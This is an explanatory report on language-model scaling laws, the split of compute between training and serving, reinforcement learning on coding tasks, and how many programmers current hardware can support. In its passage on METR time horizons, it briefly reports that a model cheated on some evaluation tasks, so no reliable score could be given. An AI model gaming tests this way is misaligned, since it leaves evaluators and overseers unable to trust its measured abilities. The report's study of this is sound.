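# Limits on scaling language models, and whether computing capacity can serve the world's programmers

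## The question and its units

A large language model is a program that produces text, including computer code, by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers have improved them largely by scaling, which means building bigger models, training them on more text and using more computing power, or "compute", for the training. In its overview *AI scaling*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these resources, describes their link to performance as consistent.

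Adding the same amount of hardware again usually improves a language model less than it did the last time. An equally large improvement takes several times as much hardware and text. Fitted formulas called scaling laws describe this pattern. The question is whether performance can keep rising as fast as before. It could slow because returns shrink, so that a training run ten times larger improves the model less than the previous tenfold increase did. It could also slow even if returns don't shrink, because nobody can get ten times the chips, electricity or text in time. Progress would not stop completely in either case. As Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out, a company with a fixed amount of compute can still do research and train new models.

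A separate question concerns use. Given the hardware and power that exist, how many programmers can work with frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time? As arithmetic this is a division, in which a token is the unit of text that a model reads or writes:

programmers served = tokens per second the hardware can produce ÷ tokens per second an average programmer uses

To estimate what the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce, Epoch AI had to assume a particular model, a typical request length and a minimum speed for each user (*Is a compute crunch coming?*, 2026). It chose Kimi K2.6, then the most capable open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on its own index. Kimi K2.6 scored eight points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI guessed from the two models' prices that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger. The same chips could therefore probably serve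 fewer programmers with the strongest closed models than with Kimi K2.6.

### Tokens, parameters and operations

A common word such as "table" is usually a single token, while a rare one such as "unparalleled" may break into three. The average token is a little shorter than an English word. Code breaks up the same way, and the line "return total / count" is about four tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. A simple model might estimate the price of a house by multiplying its floor area, number of rooms and age each by its own multiplier, then adding the results. Those three multipliers are the model's parameters, and training adjusts them until the estimates are close to real prices. A language model works in a similar way, but with billions of parameters arranged in many layers.

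Each multiplication or addition in that sum counts as one FLOP, short for floating-point operation. The toy model has three parameters and needs three multiplications and three additions (counting the first one, onto zero), for a total of six FLOP. FLOP measure the size of a computation, and FLOP per second measure the speed of a chip. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ (nearly a thousand trillion) FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training.

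Companies use several makes of chip, so analysts add them up in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is based on paper specifications and covers only arithmetic. Nvidia's later H200 counts as exactly one H100-equivalent, although its larger, faster memory helps a good deal when a model answers many users at once.

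### Training a model and running it

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text, such as "water boils at 100 degrees", and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then adjusts the parameters to make the real continuation, "Celsius", a little more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

Reinforcement learning comes later and uses the results of the model's own attempts. The model gets a buggy program and writes perhaps sixteen fixes, and the training software runs the program's tests on each. If three fixes pass, the software adjusts the parameters to make fixes like those more likely.

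Inference means running a trained model to answer a request, as when someone pastes in an error message and gets an explanation back. A coding agent makes many such requests in sequence. To repair a login page, for example, it searches the project's files, opens a few, edits one, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again, with little help from the person who started it.

Rough costs for all of this come from a pair of rules:

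training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

compute to run the model ≈ 2 × active parameters, for each token

The factor of 2 comes from the same sum as in the toy model. Epoch AI counts one multiplication and one addition per token for every parameter in use. Training requires this forward calculation and then a backward one, which works out how each parameter contributed to the error. The backward calculation takes about twice as much arithmetic because it has to find a correction for each parameter and also pass the error back to the previous layer. Training therefore takes about six operations per token for each parameter. Both rules leave out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones. Attention takes more arithmetic as the text gets longer, so the rules underestimate the computation needed for long conversations and large collections of code.

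"Active" matters because most large models are now sparse. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. For a sparse model, both rules use the number of active parameters, meaning those used to process a given token.

A.X K1, a South Korean model, serves as a worked example. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) gives it 519 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active. Its developers had 1,024 H200 chips for about 75 days and assumed that each would sustain 3.84 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about 39% of the chip's peak. The total is about 2.55 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By the training rule, each token requires 6 × 33 billion, or 198 billion, FLOP, so that total is enough to train on roughly 13 trillion tokens.

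Running the finished model takes 2 × 33 billion, or 66 billion, FLOP per token. A 2,000-token question with a 500-token answer therefore takes 1.65 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or about a sixth of a second on one H100 at peak speed. In practice the chip takes longer, mostly because data doesn't arrive from memory fast enough to keep it busy.

Training on a token therefore takes three times as much arithmetic as serving one. Once a model has served three times as many tokens as it was trained on (about 39 trillion for A.X K1 on that budget), serving has used as much arithmetic as pretraining. Over a popular model's lifetime, serving can use more arithmetic than pretraining did.

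The same rule can be used to compare models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the sizes of V4-Pro and V4-Flash, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Epoch AI gives the size of Kimi K2.6.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | FLOP to run one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 98 billion |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 64 billion |
| A.X K1 | 519 billion | 33 billion | 66 billion |
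| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 26 billion |

By this measure, a token from V4-Pro takes nearly four times as much computation as one from V4-Flash. Kimi K2.6 and A.X K1 take about the same amount per token, though one model is almost twice the size of the other. Total size still matters because the chips have to hold every parameter in memory, whether or not a given token uses it.

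The training rule suits pretraining better than reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from any of them. Each token it generates takes the same compute as in ordinary use, and a useless attempt takes as much as a good one of the same length. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, call reinforcement learning "inference-heavy" for this reason. They assume that chips run further below their peak speed during reinforcement learning than during pretraining.

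### One pool of chips

Training models and serving customers draw to a large extent on the same pool of machines, so the growth of performance and the number of programmers served are linked. Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), lists both training and deploying models as dependent on the company's access to compute. The company has built software that assigns its workloads among Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips at different cloud providers. According to one unnamed source in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs, which suggests that at least some capacity can switch between training and serving.

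In an interview for Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI policy and computing, preferred instead to divide compute between research and development and serving customers, because people at AI companies also need chips to test ideas. Spending data support this division. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. At two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data and unreleased models. These estimates measure spending and have wide error bars. Experiments probably use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the shares of actual FLOP may differ. Still, programmers short of capacity are competing more with this other R&D work than with final training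 runs.

The split between R&D and inference varies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, after R&D had the larger share the year before. Using press reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, which puts inference at about 40%. The share was lower in the first half of 2026, when less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill went to serving customers, according to its prospectus, as reported in Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The 2025 and 2026 figures come from different kinds of source, so the drop may be partly an artefact. They do show that these companies use a large part of their chips for work other than serving customers. A company could serve more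 programmers immediately by running fewer experiments, but its next model would probably be later or weaker.

Research also depends on serving customers, because their payments fund the chips. According to Forlini, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. Cutting service to make room for research would reduce the money available for more hardware.

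Model size links training and serving even more closely. Doubling the active parameters while keeping the same training text doubles the compute needed for pretraining, which happens once, and for every token the model serves. Fixed hardware can then serve about half as many tokens, if arithmetic is the limit. Halving the parameters and doubling the training text instead leaves training compute unchanged, because the rule multiplies the two, and halves the compute needed to serve each token. Whether the smaller model would be as good depends on the scaling laws, and training it requires that twice as much text exists. Developers do weigh this tradeoff. A.X K1's developers, for example, chose its configuration to hold as much knowledge as the hardware allowed while keeping response times workable.

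Programming did not always strain these limits. Early assistants such as GitHub Copilot, which appeared in 2021, suggested completions for the line or function a programmer was typing. Requests and replies were short, and the requests stopped when the programmer paused to think. An agent can work for hours on a single instruction. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) compares a person, who might send hundreds of prompts on a busy day, with an agent, which can make thousands of requests and run tests without stopping.

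The developer Martin Alderson, in *The coming AI compute crunch*, placed the change around the holidays at the end of 2025, when nearly everyone in software engineering seemed to him to have discovered how good the agents had become. This is only his impression, but it fits the events of the following months. Scientific American reported that by late March 2026 some of the heaviest users of Claude were using up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes. OpenAI decided to close Sora, its video generator, partly to move compute to coding and business products, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, attributes the shortage of early 2026 to a sudden surge in a single use, software development.

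## What more pretraining compute buys

Loss is the standard measure of how well a model predicts text. Researchers run the model on text it has not seen and average the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the actual next tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.30, and at 50% the loss would be 0.69. Scaling laws predict loss from model size, the amount of training text and compute.

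### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss depended strongly on the number of parameters, the amount of text and the compute, but only slightly on the model's shape, such as whether it had a few wide layers or many narrow ones. The loss followed a power law in each of the three, which means that multiplying one of them by ten, for example, lowers the loss by the same proportion wherever you start. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95, as long as text and compute weren't limiting the model, and ten times the compute multiplied it by about 0.89. A developer could therefore train some small models, fit a line to the results and estimate how good a large model would be before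 paying to train it.

They also worked out how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text. In their fit, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.73 and the amount of text as compute to the power 0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text. Developers did much the same for the next two years. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, and all three trained on about 300 billion tokens or slightly fewer.

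*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that the advice was wrong. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters. In one of their three methods, they set nine compute budgets and used each to train models of many different sizes, giving the smaller models more text. For each budget, the final loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models couldn't make good use of their text and larger ones had read too little. As the budget grew, the best model size and the best amount of text both increased roughly as the square root of compute. Ten times the compute should therefore go towards about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the text, which keeps the ratio at around 20 tokens per parameter.

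To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Because Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, it also needed only about a quarter of the arithmetic to produce each token.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed Kaplan's error partly to how he set the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each training step. The rate normally shrinks towards the end of training. Kaplan used a schedule of the same length for every model, so measurements taken early in a run, before the rate had shrunk, made training on less text look worse than it was. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) traced much of the gap between the two studies to Kaplan's parameter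 count. He left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers and make up a large share of a small model. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study at Kaplan's small scale and counted parameters his way, they got a result close to his. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) also recovered a law close to Kaplan's after matching his training settings and leaving out the last layer's parameters.

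### The formula

Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their results in one equation:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. It is above zero because text isn't fully predictable. Even a perfect model can't reliably predict the name that follows "my sister's name is". A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. A and B set the scale of these two terms, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

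For Gopher, the formula gives a size penalty of 0.052 and a text penalty of 0.251, for a total loss of 1.99. Most of Gopher's penalty came from having too little training text. Chinchilla's penalties are 0.083 and 0.163, for a total loss of 1.94. Its smaller size added 0.031 to the loss relative to Gopher, but its additional text reduced the loss by 0.088.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues later found mistakes in the constants (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024). They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and fitted the equation again. The original fitting software had stopped too early, which one of Hoffmann's lead authors confirmed, and the published paper had rounded β too far. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted Hoffmann's other two methods and Chinchilla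 itself. The new constants, E = 1.82, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, bring the ratio back to about 20.

### What ten times the compute buys

Only the part of the loss above E can shrink, so researchers call it the reducible loss. If a developer divides compute in the best way, both penalties fall at the same rate:

reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With Hoffmann's constants, the exponent on training compute, C, is −(0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28), or about −0.15. With the corrected constants, it is about −0.18.

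| Training compute multiplied by | Reducible loss left (Hoffmann and colleagues) | Reducible loss left (Besiroglu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 78% |
| 10 | 70% | 66% |
| 100 | 49% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 29% |

Chinchilla's reducible loss was about 0.25. With Hoffmann's constants, the first tenfold increase in compute from there lowers the loss by about 0.07, the second by 0.05 and the third by 0.04, and each increase takes ten times as much added compute as the one before. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute, or about 50 times with the corrected constants.

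This is why steady gains need exponential growth in chips and text. A company that wants to cut its models' reducible loss by 30% every year needs ten times as much compute each year, or a thousand times the original amount after three years. Adding the same number of chips each year soon has little effect. Going from one unit of compute to two removes 10% of the reducible loss, but going from ten units to eleven removes only 1.5%.

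Following the formula also makes models more expensive to run, since a hundred times the compute means ten times the parameters. Twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but a company that expects heavy use has good reason to train a smaller model on more tokens. Alibaba, for example, trained Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion tokens, or about 250 per parameter, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

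A thousand times Chinchilla's compute is about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of (xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶). The last row of the table therefore describes roughly where the frontier is now, but it extrapolates far beyond the largest of Hoffmann's nine fixed budgets, which was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), which surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that ordinary choices about training and curve fitting can change the conclusions significantly. Newer formulas may extrapolate better. When *Skaling* (2026) fitted its own formula and Chinchilla's to a restricted set of runs, the error on distant predictions was 1.6 for the new formula and 9.8 for Chinchilla's. With the full set of runs, the errors were nearly equal, at 2.3 and 2.5. The exact percentages in the table are therefore uncertain, but the general pattern of shrinking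 returns has held up since 2020.

### Loss is not capability

Loss doesn't directly measure how useful a language model is to a programmer. It averages over every token in a large body of text, including irrelevant ones like celebrity names and boilerplate, while a single wrong token can stop a program from running. Chinchilla's loss, calculated from the formula, was only about 3% lower than Gopher's, but Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU. It still did worse on four of the 57 subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

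Small improvements can make a large difference on long tasks. An agent that must get 100 steps right in a row finishes 37% of such tasks if it succeeds at each step 99% of the time, and 90% if it succeeds 99.9% of the time. A slight improvement per step could turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually works, and the loss formula can't be used to predict when that will happen. Reinforcement learning makes prediction harder still, since it can make a model much better at a task without making it better at predicting web text.

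To follow capability more directly, Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These are some of the record scores, from Epoch AI's data of September 2026:

| Model | Released | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
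| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

Progress on the index sped up in 2024. Using models released up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the record rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards. The date of the change is uncertain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. When Epoch AI split the later data by type of model, it found that ordinary models improved by 6 points a year and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, by 14. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, now puts the record at 174. Epoch AI's trend line for early December 2026 is at about 169, so the pace has held up and may have increased.

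METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do on their own, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls to half. METR originally estimated that this length doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and updated the estimates for 14 models. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used the new figures to put growth since 2024 at about tenfold a year.

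The measure is running out of tasks hard enough to test new models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the expanded set as nearly saturated. In June, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR couldn't settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. Counting the runs with cheating as failures gave about 11 hours, excluding them gave 71, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

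High scores also don't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Compute explains only part of these scores. Chinchilla and Gopher used about the same training compute, but Chinchilla scores 111 on the version of the index that includes older models and Gopher scores 104, though both estimates have wide margins. The METR results that Epoch AI set beside its compute estimates show a larger gap. Qwen2.5-72B, from September 2024, used about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and could handle tasks of about five minutes. Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model released 14 months later, reached 54 minutes, about ten times as long, with roughly half the compute (an estimated 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP).

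Within a family of similar models, more parameters usually help, though by less each time. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised the index score from 115 to 125, but going from 70 to 405 billion added only about 3.5 points. The uncertainty ranges of the two larger models overlap, so the second gain might be somewhat bigger or smaller.

### More hardware and better methods

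Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. Under Hoffmann's exponent, a year of fivefold growth removes about 22% of the reducible loss.

Better methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that this requirement had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Halving every eight months is equivalent to a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Combined with the fivefold annual growth in hardware, this increases *effective* compute about 14-fold each year. Effective compute is the amount that a developer using last year's methods would need to get the same result.

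With more hardware and better methods together, the reducible loss falls each year to about 67% of what it was. Halving it takes around 20 months, compared with 34 months from hardware alone. If training compute stopped growing and methods kept improving at the same rate, the reducible loss would fall each year to about 85% of what it was. This arithmetic assumes that a new method helps by the same factor at every scale, which may not be true.

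Chinchilla is an example of a better method saving compute. By the corrected formula, a developer could have matched Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute, using the same chips, by choosing a better model size. With the published constants, the figure is about a quarter.

But Hoffmann and colleagues needed more than 400 training runs to find that out. Kaplan's mistake also shows the risk of relying on small models, since many of his had fewer than 100 million parameters and their results were misleading about larger ones. Researchers often need to test an idea on a fairly large model before they can trust it, so slower growth in hardware would probably slow the improvement of methods too, though not in exact proportion. Besiroglu and colleagues, for example, used almost no compute to correct the Chinchilla constants from a chart in the original paper. Denain and Wu attribute a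 small share of OpenAI's R&D compute spending to final training runs, which suggests that compute-heavy research matters a great deal, though not all of the rest went on experiments.

Fivefold annual growth in the compute used for the largest training runs will be hard to sustain. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so these runs have been taking a growing share of the supply.

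### Are the returns fading?

People who think more pretraining no longer brings worthwhile gains often cite GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as its largest model so far. It scored 137.6 on Epoch AI's index, below the 142.7 scored by o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models. Faster growth in training compute doesn't seem to explain the change, since Epoch AI describes that growth over these years with a single fivefold rate.

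GPT-4.5 looks better when compared with other non-reasoning models. Epoch AI's trend for these models reaches 135.6 on the day GPT-4.5 was released, and GPT-4.5 scored two points above that. The trend includes GPT-4.5 itself, which pulls the line up slightly. There is no sign that pretraining fell behind its earlier pace, although another method had started to produce larger gains.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is a more recent case. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported hints that it was larger than any earlier public Anthropic model, and 5.7% more performance for twice the cost. Percentages on scales like these are hard to interpret, so the 5.7% figure doesn't show that the return was poor. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, Fable 5 was rated 1,932, which is 2.2% higher than the 1,890 of its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The ratings work like chess ratings,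 so a 42-point gap means Fable 5 would be expected to win about 56% of comparisons with Opus 4.8. On Epoch AI's index it scored 4.8 points higher than Opus 4.8, which is about four months of progress at the recent rate.

Whether Fable 5's score is worth double the price of Opus 4.8 depends on the task. The price matters more than the score for how many programmers can be served. If the price reflects the hardware needed, the same chips can do only half as much work with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.8.

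These cases are consistent with the diminishing returns the formula predicts. None of them shows that more pretraining has stopped improving models, but they don't rule out that returns are falling faster than predicted. A proper test would compare the largest recent models with the loss curve, which requires their losses, sizes and training compute. The leading American companies generally don't publish these figures.

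Even Grok 4, the largest known training run, provides little evidence about the effect of more pretraining. It scored 146.9 in July 2025, slightly below the 147.5 of OpenAI's o3-pro, released a month earlier. Epoch AI estimated Grok 4's compute by assuming that xAI had used about as much for pretraining as it did for Grok 3, plus an amount for reinforcement learning equal to between a tenth of that and all of it. If that is right, Grok 4 gained nearly eight points over Grok 3, which scored 139.1, with hardly any extra pretraining.

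## What reinforcement learning and longer reasoning buy

Since late 2024, AI companies have put much more compute into reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that software can check, such as maths problems and bugs in code. They have also let finished models write long stretches of reasoning before they answer. A company pays for the reinforcement learning once, during training, but pays for the reasoning every time someone uses the model.

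Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning work together. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), compared Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model probably developed from it, on problems from AIME, an American maths competition. With the same number of tokens, the reasoning model did only somewhat better. Most of its improvement came from being able to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens.

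### One training step on a coding task

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes how the company trained a model with 35 billion active parameters to fix software. Each task is a sealed-off copy of a real project, as it stood just before a developer fixed a bug. It comes with a description of the bug and with tests that the model can't see. With the company's typical settings, a training step goes like this:

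1. The model makes 16 attempts. In each one it reads files, runs commands and edits code until it finishes or reaches a limit. If between one and twelve attempts succeed, the model makes 112 more, for a total of 128. Otherwise the software drops the task as too hard or too easy.
2. A grader runs the hidden tests on every attempt. The tests that the bug caused to fail must now pass, and the tests that passed before must still pass.
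3. The software compares each score with the rest of the group, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. If 32 of the 128 attempts succeed, each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only 16 succeed, each success gets +2.65, so a rare success counts for more.
4. The software adjusts the parameters to make every token the model wrote in a successful attempt a little more probable, and every token in a failed attempt a little less. A limit on each change keeps one batch from altering the model too much.

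The company also slightly penalized long attempts, more so on tasks the model usually solved. It capped attempts at about 8,000 tokens early on and doubled the cap in stages to 128,000.

Learning this way takes a lot of compute. If each attempt is 50,000 tokens long, the model must write 6.4 million tokens to get 128 pass-or-fail results. In pretraining, the model gets a correction from every token of text. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information from each FLOP as pretraining does.

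### Whether the gains level off

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how the gains grow with compute. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems and tested it on 1,000 problems they had held back. The success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

success rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

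R₀ is the starting success rate, C is the compute used so far, and A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. In one of their comparisons, B was about 2 for their best method. The model then makes 80% of the gain by twice C_mid and 94% by four times C_mid. Nearly nine-tenths of the gain comes between a quarter of C_mid and four times C_mid, a 16-fold range, and more training on the same problems after that adds very little.

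To test the formula, they fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, then continued the run to 100,000. The results stayed close to the prediction. They also trained on maths and code together, and the success rates in both subjects followed similar curves.

The ceiling depends on the set-up, though. In one experiment, calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

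These runs were small by frontier standards. Microsoft AI puts the peak speed of the GB200, the chip Khatri's team used, at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Even at that speed, 100,000 hours come to 9 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 0.2% of the estimated total for Grok 4. The study shows that a ceiling exists for a given model and set of problems, but not where it is for the largest models.

Later studies disagree about how soon the curve bends. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps and found that an S-curve and a straight line (against the logarithm of compute) fitted almost equally well. When they continued training to nearly twice the compute, a run on maths problems stayed closer to the straight line, while a run on maths and code levelled off. Predictions were less reliable for coding tests than for maths.

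Microsoft AI and Meta, which have bigger models, both report scores that rise in a straight line on a logarithmic scale of training steps. Microsoft AI describes steady gains over thousands of steps, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows similar growth, including on tasks the model hadn't seen in training. Each tenfold increase in steps adds the same number of points, so steady progress still needs exponential growth in steps. Both companies count steps rather than FLOP, and steps take more compute as attempts get longer, so scores probably rise more slowly with compute than these charts suggest.

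More pretraining seems to improve the returns from reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess because they could train many small models and check every move. Their models had between 5 million and 1 billion parameters and received 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP of reinforcement learning. Models with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and models that had seen more pretraining text improved faster. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern in maths. In the fitted law for chess, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% to 28% as the budget grew. Nobody knows whether those shares apply to a frontier model, but the result gives some reason to expect that companies will keep needing more pretraining and more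 reinforcement learning.

One benefit of reinforcement learning is reliability. In the experiments by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, the trained model usually solved more maths problems than the original model on the first try, but fewer when both had 1,024 tries. There were exceptions, such as a planning task that the original model rarely solved, where training raised success from 3.8% to 9.9% on one try and from 34% to 51% within 1,024.

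Reliability matters a lot to programmers, and it also reduces the hardware needed. An agent that succeeds on a quarter of its independent attempts needs four attempts on average to fix a bug. If it succeeds half the time, it needs two, so it uses about half the tokens.

### Ord's estimate and Epoch AI's reply

Ord thinks that scaling up reinforcement learning is a poor way to turn compute into performance. His main evidence is a pair of charts of o1's scores on AIME, which OpenAI published with the model in September 2024. Using about a hundred times more compute to answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a similar increase in the compute used for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

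The training line is therefore about half as steep, and Ord concludes that training needs twice as many tenfold increases to get the same gain. By this reasoning, matching the gain from 100 times more compute for answering takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's later chart for o3 fits this, since the score rose from about 26% to 88% as training increased 10,000-fold. On another chart, o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, after roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning.

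Companies could accept such poor returns because they started with very little reinforcement learning. In Ord's example, increasing reinforcement learning tenfold, from 1% of pretraining compute to 10%, raises total training compute by only about 9%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, which an xAI chart suggests was true of Grok 4, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before further increases became too expensive.

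Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data are too thin for such a strong conclusion. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the original charts, and Ord read the slopes from a few points. Better methods can also make the line steeper. In the study by Khatri and colleagues, the best method improved more than twice as fast as a common older one, though the study used far less compute than o1 or o3 did. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of the total cost.

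Epoch AI is right to distrust the exact figure. Taken literally, a rise of 33 points per hundredfold increase in compute means a 60-point gain needs about 4,300 times as much compute. Ord's figure of 10,000 comes from rounding the slope to one half. If a better method doubled the slope, that figure would fall to 100.

Compute for reinforcement learning and compute for answering are also not always interchangeable. Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that they couldn't do before with any number of tokens. But it agrees with Ord that models often need long outputs to do those new tasks, and that adding compute for answering is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already solve.

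Progress on Epoch AI's capabilities index hasn't slowed since Ord wrote. This doesn't refute him, because pretraining and better methods also contributed, and companies don't publish how much reinforcement learning they used. His more basic point is that each further tenfold increase is now expensive, and this doesn't depend on the 10,000 figure.

### Tasks, environments and graders

Reinforcement learning also needs tasks, environments to attempt them in and graders to score the results. Raw material for coding tasks is plentiful. Microsoft AI started with 102 million pull requests, which are proposed changes to code, from public projects on GitHub. It kept only accepted changes that affected fewer than 15 files, included tests and linked to a description of the problem, which left about 4.87 million. The company then discarded projects that wouldn't run and tests that gave inconsistent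 results. Some of the working tasks still had descriptions as vague as "fix things", so a model would have to guess what the hidden tests required.

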